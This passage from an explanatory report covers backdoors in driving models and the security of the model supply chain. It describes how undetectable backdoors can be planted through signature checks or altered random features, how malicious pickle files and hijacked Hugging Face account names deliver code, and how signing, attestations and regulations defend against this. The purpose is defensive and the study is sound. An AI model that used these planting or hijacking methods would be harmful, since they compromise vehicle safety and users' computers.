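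How well removal works seems to depend on the amount of clean data and on how the attacker implanted the backdoor. An attack that still succeeds 50% of the time after removal would be dangerous in a car. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor.

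### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two results about a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer.

The first result applies to any classifier, but assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a check that makes the classifier give the attacker's answer only if part of the input contains a valid digital signature of the rest. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly, but doing so requires a secret key. Even a customer who could query both the clean and the backdoored classifier could not find an input on which they differ without forging a signature.

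This proof makes the standard assumption that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover a customer who can read the network's structure and weights and might find the signature check there.

The second result holds even if customers can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. One of these passes each input through a set of randomly chosen waves, called random Fourier features, and trains only the final step. The attacker draws the waves from a different distribution that looks like the normal one. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for a simple neural network with one hidden layer of random weights.

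Neither proof shows that every backdoor in a driving model is undetectable. The second does not cover the deep networks that cars use, and the first needs precise changes to the input. A camera viewing a printed sign from a changing distance would probably not capture a signature accurately enough, but someone who could alter the camera's digital signal might be able to supply one. The theorem does rule out a universal test that finds every possible backdoor by querying a model.

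### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for doing this that rely on regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change.

Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 100 when the input is 5. Instead of asking the model about 5 directly, the defender chooses a random number such as 2, asks about 7 and about 2, and subtracts the answers:

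f(7) − f(2) = 21 − 6 = 15

This is the correct answer for 5, and the model never received the input that activates the backdoor. If the model occasionally makes errors on other inputs, the defender can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and combine the results. The defender does not need to see the model's weights.

The full proofs cover correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and another class of functions with a simple mathematical structure. Road scenes have no such structure, so adding a random image to a photograph of a stop sign and later subtracting the model's answers would not reveal what the sign says. The result therefore gives carmakers no ready-made repair, but it shows that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed.

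According to Reese and colleagues, work by Goldwasser and others showed that removing a backdoor might avoid some of the difficulties of detecting one. In its final year, TrojAI added rounds for repairing models, first image classifiers and then language models.

### What a carmaker can test in a black box

A Tier-1 supplier may deliver a finished camera with a statement that the model inside is safe. The tests the carmaker can run depend mainly on what else the supplier provides.

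| What the carmaker receives | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Only the finished camera | Try suspected triggers and compare the outputs with those of another system |
| The weights as well | Search for triggers, analyse the weights, prune or fine-tune the model |
| Weights and training data | Also filter the data, retrain the model and compare the two versions |

A carmaker that has only the camera can add objects to recorded scenes and feed the scenes to the device. A tester who happened to try the right arrangement of cones would easily recognise Han and colleagues' lane attack.

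That arrangement is hard to find. With 100 kinds of object, five poses and 20 positions, a tester would have 10,000 ways to place one object. Testing them all on a single road scene would take about 17 minutes at ten images a second, and testing every pair of placements would take about 58 days. Even then, the test would miss triggers not on the list and would not include any manoeuvres.

These tests are still worth doing for common roadside objects, because they can expose natural weaknesses as well as planted ones. If the tests find nothing, the carmaker has learned only about the objects and scenes it tried.

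The carmaker could also ask for access to the weights. A supplier that wants to protect its model could run the carmaker's detection software on its own computers and return only the result, much as NIST ran research teams' detectors on models the teams never saw. But a dishonest supplier could run the software on a different model, so the carmaker would also need evidence that the tested model is the one in the camera.

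## How can a carmaker establish where a supplier's model came from?

Besides testing a model for backdoors, a carmaker needs to know whether the file it received is the one the supplier released and how the supplier made it.

| Question | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | Hash and digital signature | The supplier released a backdoored model |
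| How did the supplier make it? | Signed training records, AI bill of materials, repeated training | The records are false, or the data were poisoned |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Trigger searches, weight analysis and other tests | The tests missed the backdoor |

### Model files that run code when loaded

Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer follows when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or take control of the computer. Such malware is not itself a backdoor in the model, but on a training server it could help an attacker plant one.

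In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such files on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. Their code opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The site's scanner had not flagged either file, probably because they were compressed in an unusual way. Both files were damaged, but the malicious instructions came at the start and could run before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the files within a day. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than a finished attack.

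The pickle format is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures do not show that its use has declined, because *PickleBall* counted repositories of every age.

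Scanners search a model file for suspicious instructions before anyone loads it. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner also examines how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, although they designed the benchmark too.

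Restricted loaders instead allow only approved functions to run. The one in PyTorch, a widely used training library, failed to load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Their more flexible loader blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. The harmless models it rejected included 36 from YOLO, a family of object detectors, so a carmaker could have the same problem. Some library maintainers have turned off PyTorch's restrictions to keep their models working.

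### What weight-only formats fix

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights. Loading a Safetensors file does not run any code from it, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

Malicious code can also come in a separate file alongside the weights. In May 2026, attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model into a Hugging Face repository and told users to run an accompanying script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script installed a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. A safer format for the weights would not have protected anyone who ran the script. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six other repositories, five of which had names that included GGUF, another format designed to hold data instead of code.

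Popularity is poor evidence of where a model came from. The fake repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed two automatic patterns.

Safetensors also leaves out the network's structure, so developers can write that part themselves and avoid a backdoor hidden there. ONNX, a format engineers often use to move a model to another chip, includes the structure. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats open to code injection. Kellas and colleagues considered ONNX open to abuse only in specific settings and knew of no real attack.

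### Abandoned account names

Programs often download a model by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old name.

The substitution is harder to notice if the owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's file.

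Unit 42 registered abandoned names of models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. The researchers uploaded models containing malicious code under those names, deployed them, and gained access to the computing environments that ran them. They later removed the code. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could take over. Google now checks daily for models whose original account has disappeared.

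A developer can prevent this by requesting one exact version of a model, identified by a code computed from its contents. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage.

### Signing a model, step by step

Requesting an exact version prevents a later substitution, but does not show who published the model in the first place. A digital signature can. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works with several kinds of signing key. With Sigstore, an open signing service, the procedure is as follows:

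1. The software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The developer or training system proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the manifest.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
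6. The recipient checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

The recipient has to know in advance whose identity to expect. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files with their own account, and the signature would have been valid.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as protection against an insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log makes such a release visible but doesn't prevent it, so somebody has to monitor the log. It also offers little protection when attackers control the release system, as in the second attack on LiteLLM.

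A Tier-1 supplier that doesn't want a public log to reveal its releases can run a private Sigstore service or sign with its own keys. However, anyone who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files.

OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and demonstrates how to check a signature on DashCamNet, a detector for dashboard-camera images. A carmaker that gets an NVIDIA model from another site has to check whether that copy comes with a signature.

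Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tried signing models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The signature identifies the account that uploaded the model, not the people who trained it. NVIDIA has since extended the signing format to the instructions and scripts that AI agents use (*Verify Signed Agent Skills*). But signed models are rare among open-source releases, according to Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

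### Attestations for training runs

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature does not cover anything that happened between training and that moment. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could change the model between training and release. It also recommends signed statements about how the model was made. In simplified form, such an attestation reads:

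model X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by A

For a lane detector, X is the hash of the finished weights. P includes the training code's version and settings, I contains the hashes of the base model and datasets, and A is the person or system that signs. Google (2023) proposed recording this with SLSA, a framework that software companies already use to document how they build programs.

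The signature shows who made the attestation, but the attestation can still be false. An engineer who writes it by hand could leave out a poisoned dataset. It is safer for the training platform to create the attestation automatically and keep the signing key where engineers cannot reach it, because an attacker then has to compromise the platform to produce a false one.

### A bill of materials for a lane detector

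An AI bill of materials collects this information for the whole model in a form that software can search. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. According to Verma and Patel, SPDX's AI profile covers a model's name, version and authors, the origin and licence of its datasets, its provenance and the software it depends on. CycloneDX can list the earlier models a model was derived from and the steps used to build it.

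The entry below is for an invented lane detector. Letters stand for the hashes.

| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Lane detector 4.2, hash B | Tier-1 supplier's signature |
| Base model | Public image encoder 1.0, hash A; training data not disclosed | Publisher's signature |
| Datasets | 120,000 fleet images and 30,000 purchased images, one root hash for each set | Signatures from the recording vehicles and the seller |
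| Annotator | Contractor K; contractor M checked a sample | Annotation log |
| Training code | Exact code version and list of packages | Training attestation |
| Conversion | 8-bit version for the camera chip, hash C | Conversion attestation |

The companies have to agree where to record the annotator, for example in the description of how they prepared the dataset. If contractor K later turns out to have mislabelled images, the carmaker can search its bills of materials for every model that used K's work. The entry "not disclosed" is also useful, because it shows the carmaker which information is missing. Verma and Patel warn that a bill of materials cannot reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor is hidden in the learned weights.

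### Repeating or proving the training

A carmaker that does not want to rely on the supplier's word can ask for stronger evidence that the model was trained as recorded. But if the recorded data were poisoned, the model will have a backdoor even when the training record is accurate, so the carmaker has to check the data separately.

**Reproducible training** means repeating the recorded training and comparing the weights. An exact match shows that nobody edited the weights after training. But they can differ even if nobody edited them, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors do many additions at once, in an order that can vary, and the small differences grow during training.

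Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and the auditor generally needs the same software and type of processor. The auditor also has to pay to repeat the whole training run, which may be affordable for a small lane detector but not for a large driving model.

**Proof of learning**, which researchers proposed in 2021, reduces the cost by repeating only parts of the training. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The auditor starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the result if

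‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

Here W is the supplier's next set of saved weights, W′ is the auditor's result, and δ is the difference the auditor tolerates. With 1,000 intervals, repeating ten takes about 1% of the computation used for the full training. If the supplier forged a single interval, ten chosen at random would miss it 99% of the time. The auditor can instead choose the intervals with the largest changes, but a supplier could spread a change over many intervals.

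The method also requires storage for the saved copies of the model. A model with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 1,000 copies need 400 gigabytes. The tolerance δ, which the auditor needs because of rounding differences, is a larger problem. Other researchers later exploited it to forge training histories that passed the check without repeating the original training. The method can expose careless records, but a carmaker should not rely on it against a determined supplier.

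**Trusted hardware** runs the training in a protected part of the processor's memory, which the computer's operator normally cannot read or change. The chip then uses a built-in key to sign a statement about the program it ran. This method requires suitable processors, usually slows training somewhat, and makes the carmaker dependent on the chip maker.

Researchers have extracted such keys from server processors by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. This requires physical access, which a supplier has to its own servers, so the evidence would be stronger if an independent company operated them. CoSAI lists combining model signing with this kind of protected computing as an area for further research.

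### From the original model to the car

A signature covers one exact set of files. When a Tier-1 supplier fine-tunes the model or converts it for a camera chip, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. CoSAI therefore recommends a new signature after every such step, with a record that links the new file to the previous one. For the invented lane detector, the chain would look like this:

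| File | Who signs it | Link to the previous file |
|---|---|---|
| A: base model | Publisher | None |
| B: trained lane detector | Tier-1 supplier | Training attestation that names A |
| C: 8-bit version for the chip | Tier-1 supplier | Conversion attestation that names B |
| D: camera update | Carmaker | List of contents that names C |

Suppose the carmaker tested model B for backdoors, and the supplier then signed model C without recording that it came from B. Every signature would still be valid, and the car would install the update. But nobody could show that the model in the car came from the one the carmaker had tested.

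The carmaker can check this link by repeating the conversion, which usually takes far less computation than training. If the same input, tool and settings produce hash C again, the supplier has not added anything. Some conversion tools time several versions of each operation on the chip and keep the fastest, so two runs can produce different files even without tampering. The supplier would then have to record which versions the tool kept so that the carmaker can reuse them. The carmaker also has to test C itself, because conversion can activate a backdoor that was dormant in B even if the supplier has not tampered with it.

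The car checks only the last signature in the chain. A typical secure update works like this:

1. The camera's computer checks the signature with the carmaker's public key, which it keeps in protected memory.
2. It recalculates the hash of the update.
3. It rejects versions older than the installed one, so that an attacker cannot bring back a signed model with a known flaw.
4. It installs the update.

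The car should check the model again when it starts, because someone might have altered the stored file since installation. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before the model is loaded. If the computer hashes 500 megabytes a second, checking a 50-megabyte lane detector takes a tenth of a second, but checking a 20-gigabyte driving model takes 40 seconds. For very large models, CoSAI suggests hashing parts of each file separately, which lets the computer check several parts at once. A check at startup misses changes made in memory while the car is driving.

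### What the contract should cover

A carmaker cannot do most of these checks without the supplier's cooperation, so the contract has to require it. Vehicle rules may require some supplier controls, but the carmaker can specify the exact files and records in the contract.

**Access to the weights** lets the carmaker analyse the model and search for triggers. If the supplier refuses to give the carmaker the weights, an independent laboratory could test them. The laboratory would record the hash of the model it tested, and the conversion record would link that hash to the file in the camera.

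**Audit rights** should cover training logs, annotation records and the servers that sign releases, and should extend to any subcontractor that worked on the model. Chang recommends that security assessments of a supplier include its AI tools, how it manages software packages, and its duties after an incident.

The contract should require **notice of changes** to the base model, datasets, annotators, training software and conversion tools. The carmaker can see from a new hash that the model has changed, but not why. The contract should also set a deadline for reporting security incidents. For example, a supplier that had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM would have to list the models it had trained or stored on the affected computers.

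**A retained clean baseline** is an earlier model that the carmaker has tested and archived with its data and code. Engineers can compare a new version's accuracy with the baseline's for each class. In the BadNets experiment, this comparison would have shown the drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs. After an incident, the carmaker could return to the baseline, but would have to digitally sign it as a new version so that cars accept it.

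The archived model may already contain an undiscovered backdoor. A baseline would be more reliable if a separate team built it using a different base model and data the supplier had never handled. This would cost more, but the carmaker could use the same baseline to check several later versions.

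## What do vehicle rules and standards require?

A contract gives a carmaker only the access and records that its supplier agrees to. Vehicle rules add duties that the two companies cannot waive, but few mention poisoning. One requirement in the EU AI Act mentions both data poisoning and model poisoning, but it does not apply directly to most models that drive cars. The other rules cover a poisoned model only through general duties. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

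| Rule or standard | Status | How it covers poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | General duties on cyber risks and suppliers |
| UN Regulation 156 | In force | General duties on software updates |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not yet in force | General safety duties |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard | General threat analysis |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Safety requirements for datasets |
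| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | By name |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software ban starts with model year 2027 | Restricts software by country, whether poisoned or not |
| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Apply to new vehicle types since January 2026 | General security and update duties |

### UN Regulation 155 and suppliers

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for many countries. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker must pass two checks before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An authority first examines the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority then examines the vehicle type. Guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) describe the first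 check as an audit of the company and the second as an assessment and test of the vehicle.

Both checks cover suppliers. The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers, and must identify the supplier-related risks for each vehicle type. The authority checks the documents to see whether the carmaker has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain.

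An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider. It does not mention poisoning, training data or machine learning, and it uses the word "backdoors" only for a way of breaking into a server. Three of its entries could still apply to a tampered model:

- staff who abuse their access to servers
- software that someone manipulates before an update, while the update process itself works correctly
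- supplied hardware or software that someone has engineered to enable an attack

The third entry describes a backdoored model fairly well, but the only required countermeasure is to follow good practice in developing software and hardware. The annex does not tell the carmaker to audit labels or search for triggers. The entry on staff covers servers "related to vehicles in the field", which may not include a server used only to train models. These gaps don't excuse the carmaker from considering such risks, because the regulation also requires it to consider any other relevant risk.

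The regulation gives the authority some power over a supplier that wants to keep its model secret. The carmaker or supplier must provide enough information for the checks, and the authority must refuse approval if it receives too little. The authority treats this information as confidential. However, the regulation does not define "enough" for a trained model, so an authority could accept a description of the supplier's security processes without seeing the weights or the training data.

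After approval, the carmaker has to monitor its vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year. It also has to provide data that help investigators analyse an attack. To analyse a suspected backdoor, investigators would need the sensor recordings and the exact version of the model, but the regulation does not specify either.

### UN Regulation 156 and software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a second management system for software updates. Its purpose, according to the German engineering company NewTec, is to keep vehicle software safe and legally compliant throughout its life. The carmaker must be able to identify the software versions in an approved system and check that nobody has altered them. Before releasing an update, it must assess whether the change affects the vehicle's approval. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software in the car to the approval.

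For a lane detector, this produces a record of which version each car should have and what changed between versions. The regulation protects the update on its way to the car, but an update can meet these requirements and still contain a backdoor that the supplier trained into the model months earlier.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 will cover vehicles that can perform the whole driving task themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN vehicle forum approved the rules in June. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

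The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that these countries have to write the requirements into their own law.

*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from the vehicle-regulation document site GlobalAutoRegs, reports that both texts rely more on the carmaker's safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. An authority can therefore ask about poisoned data, but what it learns will depend on which questions it thinks to ask.

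The data provisions AUTOCRYPT describes concern an in-vehicle recorder that stores operating data from around safety-related events. Such a recorder could help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it does not show where the model's training data came from.

Governments are discussing issues that the regulation leaves open. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a separate management system for AI, which would cover the data lifecycle, model development, testing and changes to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal would regulate AI through a company's processes, so authorities would not need a special test for each product or a new approval for each model update. Audits would then cover training data, but the proposal would not by itself require a search for backdoors. Authorities would also have fewer occasions to examine changed models, because updates would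 not each need a new approval.

Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident. The United Kingdom has examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. One independent audit could then cover several carmakers, but suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear, according to the British paper. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

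### How the ISO standards divide the work

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 identify what an attacker could target in a vehicle, how, and with what consequences, then set security goals and check that the design meets them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes this as security engineering across the vehicle's whole life. The standard also requires the carmaker and supplier to agree in writing on who does which part of the security work. It has no separate procedure for trained models, so engineers have to add poisoning to the threat analysis themselves.

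ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It mainly addresses the risk that a model may behave dangerously because of errors or gaps in its design, training or data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the kind of data management this involves, in which engineers link each safety requirement for the model to requirements for its dataset and can trace the links in both directions.

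A poisoned dataset can go undetected under both standards. Suppose the safety team accepts a lane dataset if no more than 1% of its annotations are wrong. Twenty redrawn lanes in TuSimple's 3,626 training images amount to about 0.55%, so the dataset would pass, although Han and colleagues showed that 20 were enough for a backdoor. The security team might protect the servers without examining the annotations. To close this gap, the security team would list the annotation contractor as a possible attacker, and the safety team would require a second, independent annotator.

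*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says ISO/PAS 8800 and related safety standards are a useful foundation but hard to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data. Data quality standards such as ISO/IEC 5259 can supply some of the missing detail.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly reaches cars indirectly

Article 15 of the AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A supplier that buys a dataset and fine-tunes a downloaded model could face both kinds of attack.

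However, Article 2 makes an exception for products under certain older EU laws, including the type-approval law for motor vehicles. An AI system that is a safety component of a car can count as high-risk, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests, but Article 15 does not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for such systems.

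The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), predate the AI Act. Future rules or amendments could bring the substance of the Act's Article 15 into vehicle approval, but the wording "take into account" lets the Commission decide how.

The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little difference to a car's lane detector, since Article 15 would not have applied to it directly. It matters more for AI that manages road traffic, which the Act lists separately as high-risk. If a model that controls traffic lights is a safety component, its provider will have to meet Article 15 from December 2027.

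### The US ban by country of origin

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, restricts software and hardware from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. It covers passenger cars and other road vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

**Covered software** includes software for a vehicle's communication system and for an automated driving system, meaning a system that can perform the whole driving task. Driver-assistance software that needs constant human supervision does not count as automated driving. **Covered hardware** includes only parts of the communication system, so the rule does not ban a lidar or camera merely because it supports automated driving.

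The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt, as long as no company with the prohibited links maintains or alters it after that date.

Carmakers and importers must submit declarations of conformity certifying that they comply and have checked their supply chain. They must keep the supporting records for ten years. The department first proposed requiring bills of materials, but the final rule lets them choose other evidence.

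The case for a ban by country is that a government could order a company to plant a backdoor and keep it secret. Neither tests nor signatures can rule this out. A ban also works before anyone finds evidence of tampering, and officials can check a company's ownership more easily than a model's millions of weights.

The argument against restricting suppliers by nationality is that a company's nationality doesn't show what a particular model has learned. A well-documented Chinese model might be clean, while an American one might have been trained on poisoned web data or had its weights altered by an intruder. The attacks on LiteLLM did not depend on who owned the company. Test results and training records provide evidence about the particular model, though neither is conclusive. A carmaker that has replaced a prohibited supplier therefore still has to examine the new supplier's model.

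### China's rules

China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496). They have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and from 1 January 2028 they will also apply to types already approved. Like the UN regulations, they require management systems for security and updates, but GB 44495 also sets technical requirements and tests for the vehicle, which focus on areas such as external connections, communications, updates and stored data. A poisoned model would come under the general duty to manage security risks.

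A newer standard, GB 44721, covers vehicles that can drive themselves under defined conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026 and that it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the UN draft but contains additional and more detailed provisions.

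### One lane model under every regime

Suppose a Tier-1 supplier downloads an openly released image encoder, fine-tunes it to detect lanes and sells it inside a front camera. A carmaker uses the camera for lane keeping under a driver's supervision, and later in a car that drives itself on motorways. The table shows what the carmaker would have to document under the rules, and what it would normally document if it followed the voluntary standards.

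| Regime | Documents for the lane model |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Supplier risks, risk assessment, countermeasures and security tests |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software version, integrity data and the effect of each update on the approval |
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | For the self-driving version: safety management, safety case and monitoring |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and the division of security work with the supplier |
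| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset requirements, their link to safety requirements, and test results |
| EU AI Act | Nothing directly under Article 15 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | For the self-driving version: who developed the software, and a declaration if the rule covers it |
| China's standards | Security and update management, and the results of the required tests |

The US rule is the hardest to apply to this model if the encoder's publisher is Chinese. The rule exempts open-source software unless a company modifies it for proprietary use and does not share the result. A supplier that fine-tunes the encoder and keeps the new weights private may therefore lose the exemption. The rule also defines open-source software in terms of human-readable source code, which fits a program much better than a file of weights. The carmaker would be wise to ask the Commerce Department before relying on the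 exemption.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage dependencies on contracted suppliers, but the encoder's publisher offers it as a free download and has no contract with anyone in this chain. The carmaker can still treat the encoder as a risk in the Tier-1 supplier's product and require that supplier to record the encoder's origin and test the finished model. But neither company can use the regulation to make the publisher disclose the encoder's training data.
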